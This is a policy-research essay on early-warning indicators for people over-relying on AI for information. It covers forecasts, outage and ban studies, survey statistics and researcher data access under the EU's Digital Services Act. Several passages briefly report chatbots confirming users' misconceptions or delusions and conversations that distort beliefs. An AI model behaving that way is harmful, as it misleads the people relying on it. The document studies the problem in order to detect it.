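The median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6% in 2025, and 30% by 2040. This implies fairly slow growth. If the odds of daily companionship use grew as fast as the odds of weekly AI news use did between 2025 and 2026, the share would pass 30% by about 2030, ten years earlier than the median expert expected.

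Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of American internet users had used AI for emotional or social purposes at least once in six months. This doesn't show that the experts were too cautious, because the figure isn't limited to daily use.

Skill at forecasting AI's technical progress may not carry over to forecasting its adoption, which depends on millions of people changing their habits. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records of forecasting AI technology have done much worse at forecasting politics and culture. Reliance on AI for information depends on politics and culture as well as technology.

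In spring 2026, LEAP asked whether AI would make Americans better or worse at certain skills over the next 20 years. Among experts, 58% expected people to get better at making difficult decisions and 73% at solving problems. The public was more divided, with 37% expecting better decisions and 39% worse ones, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Experts may know more about what AI can do, but they are also unusually well placed to benefit from it. The question didn't separate decisions made with AI's help from decisions made alone, and people could easily make better decisions with AI while getting worse at making them without it.

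The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the next round, which asked about large-scale harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. Panelists most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure to cause such an event. Experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Those who expected more authoritarian countries mentioned surveillance, censorship and repression, but the published highlights do not mention people relying on AI for information.

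LEAP's published highlights include no forecast of how many people will use AI as their main source of information, act on its answers without checking, or lose the ability to find things out in other ways. The Reuters Institute asked 17 media experts what 2026 would bring, and one theme of their answers was that AI was becoming a primary way to get news, according to iMEdD Lab. However, they gave no figure that anyone could later check.

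The 280 news executives in a Reuters Institute survey expected search traffic to fall by another 43% within three years, according to AI News Dashboard. Chartbeat measured a 40% fall in visits from Google Search in just the year to July 2026. Part of that year came before the forecast, which seems to date from around the start of 2026, but the decline has probably been faster than the publishers expected.

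## Indicators that would give early warning

Adoption rates can't show when a harm will occur, so people who want to prevent it need leading indicators, which are measures that change before the harm happens. Tests of whether people accept planted errors come closest to measuring over-reliance itself, but no one seems to repeat them regularly. Most regularly published figures measure use instead.

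### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator changes early enough for someone to act. For example, a fall in a local newspaper's readership is a better warning that a town will lose its reporting than the newspaper's closure, because the reporters have gone by the time it closes.

An early-warning indicator should also separate harmful reliance from sensible reliance. The number of weekly ChatGPT users doesn't, because it rises whether people are copying good answers or bad ones. Separating the two requires more detailed records. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving programming problems with chatbots, recorded what each person asked, what the chatbot replied and what the person did next. If someone asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it and the person then applied the wrong code, the study counted that as over-reliance.

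Researchers need to repeat survey questions with the same wording, or they can't tell a change in behavior from a change in the question. But old wording can go out of date. If AI is built into phones and office software, fewer people will recognize what they use as a "chatbot." Pollsters can handle this by asking half their sample the old question and the other half the new one for a year.

Finally, an indicator should be hard for an interested party to manipulate. A company that wanted more people to open its cited sources could shorten its answers so that readers had to click for the rest. When OpenAI changed how ChatGPT displayed links to brands, visits to homepages jumped within three weeks, although people's habits had presumably not changed.

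### How "Artificial Canaries" chooses what to watch

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes a method for choosing early warning signs. Cremer and Whittlestone first published the method in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The method begins with an event, such as the large-scale manipulation of voters. Researchers ask experts from several fields which milestones would come before it. The experts then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. A milestone is a "canary" if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is the only route to something important.

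Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with a hypothetical example of how better language models could harm political systems. They suggest interviewing people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back, though they did not hold these interviews themselves. One likely answer in 2021 was that automated accounts were bad at conversation, so voters noticed and left. Specialists in machine learning and in how language develops would then map the advances that could fix this. Sentiment analysis, which detects the emotion in text, might turn out to be a canary, or early warning sign.

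That obstacle is now gone, as AI's success against elite debaters showed. The next obstacle is getting people to talk about politics with chatbots, since everyday conversations with them seldom turn to it. An indicator of technical capability would have given years of warning that manipulation was becoming possible, but little idea of when it would become common.

A graph for reliance on AI would therefore need to include people's habits and publishers' finances. Suppose experts drew one for the loss of independent sources. When people stop opening the sources an AI cites, publishers lose income, errors go unnoticed, and readers get less practice at judging sources. How often people open cited sources would be a candidate canary, or early warning sign, because arrows would lead from it to all three effects.

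Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that such graphs are uncertain and that the harm may follow a warning too quickly for anyone to prepare. The method also can't warn of a harm nobody has thought of. They favor a low bar for calling something a canary, because missing a real one could be far worse than wasting some effort watching a harmless one.

### Nine candidates

The lead times in this table are rough judgments, since no one has yet watched these harms develop from start to finish.

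| Indicator | Current reading | Likely lead time | Main false alarm | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as main source | 1% for news in 48 markets, 2026 | Several years | AI replaces a worse source | Pollsters, statistics offices |
| Acceptance of planted errors | People followed 80% of wrong answers in a puzzle experiment | Months to years | People are used to a more accurate AI | Universities, government institutes |
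| Confidence rising faster than accuracy | US adults with little or no confidence in AI information fell from 64% to 49%, 2024 to 2026; no matching accuracy figure | One to three years | AI has improved just as much | Pollsters working with testers |
| Use outrunning trust | 11% of US adults get government information from chatbots daily; 7% trust it highly | One to two years | Doubtful users check the answers | Pollsters |
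| Opening of cited sources | 1% of visits to Google pages with a summary, March 2025 | One to three years | The answer was enough | Search companies, browsing panels |
| Decline of alternative sources | Google Search visits to publishers down 40% in the year to July 2026 | None for publishers, years for AI answers | Readers arrive by other routes | Publishers, traffic firms |
| Concentration | ChatGPT had 81% of sessions at six chatbots, September 2026 | Unknown | People prefer one good product | Traffic firms, regulators |
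| Harmful patterns in conversations | Severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations, December 2025 | Weeks to months | The mix of users changes | AI companies |
| Dependence when AI is unavailable | Small investors traded about 6% less during ChatGPT outages, 2023 to 2024 | Years | Brief inconvenience | Researchers, after outages or in trials |

The share of people who rely mainly on AI for information, news or advice is easy to measure repeatedly and hard for a company to manipulate. Pollsters would also need to ask which source AI had replaced, since the change could be for the better.

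Answers to an AP-NORC survey question could show whether people are starting to treat AI as a judge of other sources. In 2026, AP-NORC asked people what would make them likely to consider information factual. Only 9% said they would be extremely or very likely to do so if an AI had verified it, compared with 49% if scientists had. AI verification had the lowest share of the 12 characteristics in the question. A rapid rise in that share would be worth noticing.

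Tests with planted errors should also include correct answers, because someone who rejected everything the AI told her would never accept an error. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers is more informative than the rate for wrong answers alone. It was 13 percentage points in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If the gap shrank over the years on questions of equal difficulty, people would be getting worse at telling good answers from bad. Testers would have to keep the questions secret and write new ones regularly. They would also have to keep errors fairly rare, or participants would learn to be suspicious.

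Rising confidence in AI is alarming only if accuracy hasn't kept up. AP-NORC's respondents became more confident in AI information between 2024 and 2026, but the share who found it easy to know whether information in general was true hardly changed, from 36% to 37%. Chatbots probably became more accurate over the same period, so the rise in confidence may be justified. A better measure would have the same people answer factual questions with AI and rate how sure they were.

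The gap between use and trust widened from 3 points in 2024 to 4 in 2026, a change that could easily be due to chance.

People may already open cited sources too rarely for a further drop to give much warning. If they click on a source in 1% of visits, that rate can't fall much further, even if they become far less careful. A search company could instead measure whether people open sources more often when a summary is wrong. If they don't, they are catching few errors by checking sources.

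The decline in visits to publishers' websites comes too late to warn publishers, but it may give years of warning before AI answers get worse for lack of good reporting. Counting the reporters who still attend council meetings or court hearings would be a more direct measure of reporting, though slower and more expensive.

Concentration doesn't predict when an error will happen, only roughly how many people it would reach.

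Harmful patterns in conversations could give the fastest warning, because companies can analyze conversations every day. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of behavior that accompany measured over-reliance and describes this as a first step toward detecting it in real time. A company could search its records for such patterns without planting errors in its AI's answers. However, the patterns may not hold for other tasks, and the company would be evaluating its own product.

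### What happens when AI is unavailable

Outages and bans show what people do without AI, which may differ from what they say they would do. In 2023, Italy briefly banned ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that software developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately afterward.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that productivity recovered quickly from its fall after Italy banned ChatGPT. Over the same period, Google searches in Italy about VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, rose, and more Italians used Tor, a network that can get around blocks. Productivity may therefore have recovered because people regained access to ChatGPT, not because they learned to manage without it. Estimates of the ban's effect are also probably too low, because they average people who lost access with people who didn't.

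The effect also varied with experience. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced programmers produced more and better work when the ban began, though this effect shrank within days. The paper suggests that ChatGPT might have been distracting them. A simple measure of output would not have shown that beginners may have been relying on ChatGPT in ways that didn't help.

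Stock markets provide more frequent tests of reliance on AI, because ChatGPT sometimes fails during trading hours. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao of eight outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. US trading volume fell by roughly 10%, but only after about half an hour. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place trades. The fall was larger for companies that had released news that day, and among professional investors than among small ones.

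*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) uses outages to study concentrated influence as well as dependence. It compares trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days. During the outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and share prices moved together less. The strongest common pattern in returns explained 11.4% of the variation across the market, compared with 17.0% at the comparison times. We would expect prices to move together less during outages if ChatGPT normally gives many investors similar ideas.

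This study is one of the few attempts to detect shared AI influence in real decisions, but its comparison depends heavily on just 21 events. The data cover about 1.6 million short intervals of trading in individual stocks, but a market-wide movement affects all stocks at once. The estimated 27.5% fall in market-wide volatility seems very large beside a 6% fall in small investors' trading, and some outages may simply have happened on calm days. The data also don't include what anyone asked ChatGPT.

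Less trading isn't necessarily harmful. He finds signs that small investors' selling while ChatGPT was available was partly an overreaction, so losing access for an hour may have helped some of them.

Researchers can also pay people to give up AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants, so people couldn't easily switch to another. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. The time they spent working didn't detectably change. In 7.7% of their comments about the two weeks, people mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

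Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the fall was unrelated to how much time they spent with AI each day. If information habits follow the same pattern, how long someone has used AI could be a better sign of dependence than daily use, which is what most surveys ask about. This is a big assumption, because the result concerns loneliness and comes from a single study.

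Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users probably didn't take part. The amount people want in return for giving up AI could be an indicator of reliance. If researchers made the same offer every year and fewer people accepted it, AI would be getting harder to do without, though perhaps only because it was getting more useful.

Small studies can suggest what to measure. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to go without language models for four working days. Several found it surprisingly hard to turn their questions into search terms, and some put tasks off until the study ended. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. Ten people chosen for their dependence can't show how common these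 difficulties are, but researchers could time a larger group looking up answers without AI and repeat the test every year.

Some effects of using AI may persist after people stop using it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks for a week, with or without ChatGPT, and tested them again a month later. The boost to creativity disappeared once ChatGPT was gone, but the ideas of those who had used it remained more alike.

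Outages of one chatbot are becoming a weaker test of reliance on AI as alternatives improve. If people carry on as usual when ChatGPT fails, they may manage well without AI, or they may have switched to Gemini. A better test would block every assistant, give people factual questions, and record how many they answer correctly and how long they take.

### Telling a real change from noise

AP-NORC found that daily use of chatbots for government information rose from 6% to 11% between its polls of 1,019 people in 2024 and 1,036 in 2026. It gives a margin of error of 4.1 points for the second poll. The 5-point rise is not meaningless just because it is smaller than the sum of the two polls' margins, which is about 8 points.

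The stated margin applies to shares near 50%, where chance has the most effect. For a share *p*, the margin is the stated one multiplied by 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). That gives about 2.6 points for the 11% and, assuming a similar stated margin in 2024, about 1.9 points for the 6%. Chance errors in two separate polls partly cancel out, so the margin for the difference is √(2.6² + 1.9²), or about 3.2 points. The 5-point rise is larger than that, so it is a real change.

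A rise from 6% to 8% would also have had a margin of error of about 3 points, so nobody could have distinguished it from no change. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a further 2-point rise, from 11% to 13%, AP-NORC would need about 7,500 people in each poll.

Comparing each poll only with the one before it can miss a slow change. If daily use rose by 2 points in each of the next four polls, each rise would look like noise, but the total would be 8 points. Pollsters can catch such a change by also comparing each result with a fixed starting year.

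### Why averages can miss heavy users

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 4% of US adults said they used chatbots almost constantly. If the share of these people who never check an answer were to double from, say, 25% to 50%, the share of all US adults who never check would rise by only 1 point, even though this group is the most exposed to AI's errors.

An ordinary poll includes too few heavy users to measure changes among them reliably. A poll of 1,000 adults would include about 40. With a sample design like AP-NORC's, the margin of error for a change between two such polls would be about 28 points, so even a doubling from 25% to 50% could be chance. If researchers recruited 1,000 heavy users for each poll instead, the margin would be under 6 points.

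Averages can hide changes in other sources for the same reason. Columbia Business School describes a study that found overall traffic to Wikipedia held steady after ChatGPT's release, but readership fell noticeably for articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write. Total traffic alone would have given no warning. The same could happen with news if visits to big national sites held up while local sites lost readers.

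Researchers could deal with this by following particular groups over time, such as teenagers, people who live alone or people with no regular doctor. But each extra group adds cost and makes it more likely that an alarming number will appear by chance.

### Who has the data

AI companies have the most detailed evidence and mostly decide what to publish. OpenAI worked with outside economists on Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study, and Anthropic staff took part in Sharma and colleagues' study of distorting conversations. Such work is valuable, but a company can stop publishing a data series or change its categories, and it has the most reason to do so when the figures look bad.

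The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, could give outsiders more access to internal company data. Under Article 40(4), researchers approved by regulators may request this data from the largest services to study risks to society, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to receive that designation, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The resulting duties apply from January 2027.

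It is unclear how much researchers will be able to see. Vermeulen and Lemoine note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the designation concerns ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers might learn which websites ChatGPT cites but not how often it confirms a user's delusion. Article 40(12) also gives researchers the right to access public data without vetting, but most chatbot conversations are private.

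Getting access has been slow so far. According to the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the vetting rules took effect in October 2025, 20 months late. That week AlgorithmWatch requested data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay to read the AI summary. This data would be one of the most useful indicators in the table, because Google can count every search.

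DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes another team that requested TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. In February 2026, the team heard that its request had failed on five of seven grounds. Among other things, it hadn't sufficiently shown its independence from commercial interests. By May 19, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Strict vetting protects people's privacy, but an indicator that takes months to obtain can't give early warning of changes that happen faster than that.

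The same law makes large services publish yearly assessments of the risks they pose. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that Google had added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list. It also points out that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping people safe. Still, a new risk on a company's list is a sign that its staff have noticed something.

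Government bodies can ask questions that companies would rather avoid. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has surveyed people about political research and emotional support. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the share of people in the UK who have turned to AI for emotional support or company at more than one in three. AISI also followed an online community about the companion app CharacterAI and found that negative posts jumped during outages, with some people describing symptoms of withdrawal. People who post there are probably among the app's most attached users, so this is weak evidence about everyone else, but it is easy to collect and doesn't require the company's permission.

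Statistics offices have the largest samples but mainly ask whether people use AI. If Eurostat also asked whether AI was their main source of information, about 330,000 people would answer, enough to detect a change of less than half a percentage point across the EU.

### The argument over alarm thresholds

A government could decide in advance to respond when a measure reaches a set level, such as 10% of adults relying on AI as their main source of news. But nobody knows which level is dangerous. Ten percent might be harmless in a country with accurate chatbots and a strong press, but serious in one where a single chatbot has replaced the only independent newspaper. The right level also changes as AI improves, since accepting nearly every answer is more sensible when 99% are correct than when 80% are.

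A company could also adjust its product to stay just below a fixed threshold, and officials could wrongly cite a figure below it as proof that all is well. False alarms would be common too. If a government checked nine unrelated indicators each year, and each had a 2.5% chance of appearing to worsen when nothing had changed, at least one would give a false alarm about one year in five.

Without an agreed threshold, people can always argue that next year's data will settle the matter. They also get used to rising numbers, so a figure that would have seemed alarming in 2024 may look normal by 2028. Agreeing on a threshold in advance requires people to fix the question, the population and the denominator before they know the result, which makes it harder for an interested party to pick the most flattering measure afterward.

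Much of the disagreement goes away if crossing a threshold triggers something cheap, such as a follow-up study. Suppose the study costs $1 million and catching a real problem early would prevent $50 million of harm. The study is worth funding if there is more than a 2% chance that the problem is real. Banning a product or redesigning a search engine would need much stronger evidence.

For example, a government might fund a larger test if the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones shrank by 5 points. It might then ask companies for changes only if the larger test confirmed that the gap had shrunk. It could also set each threshold to expire after two years, so officials would have to reconsider it as the models changed.
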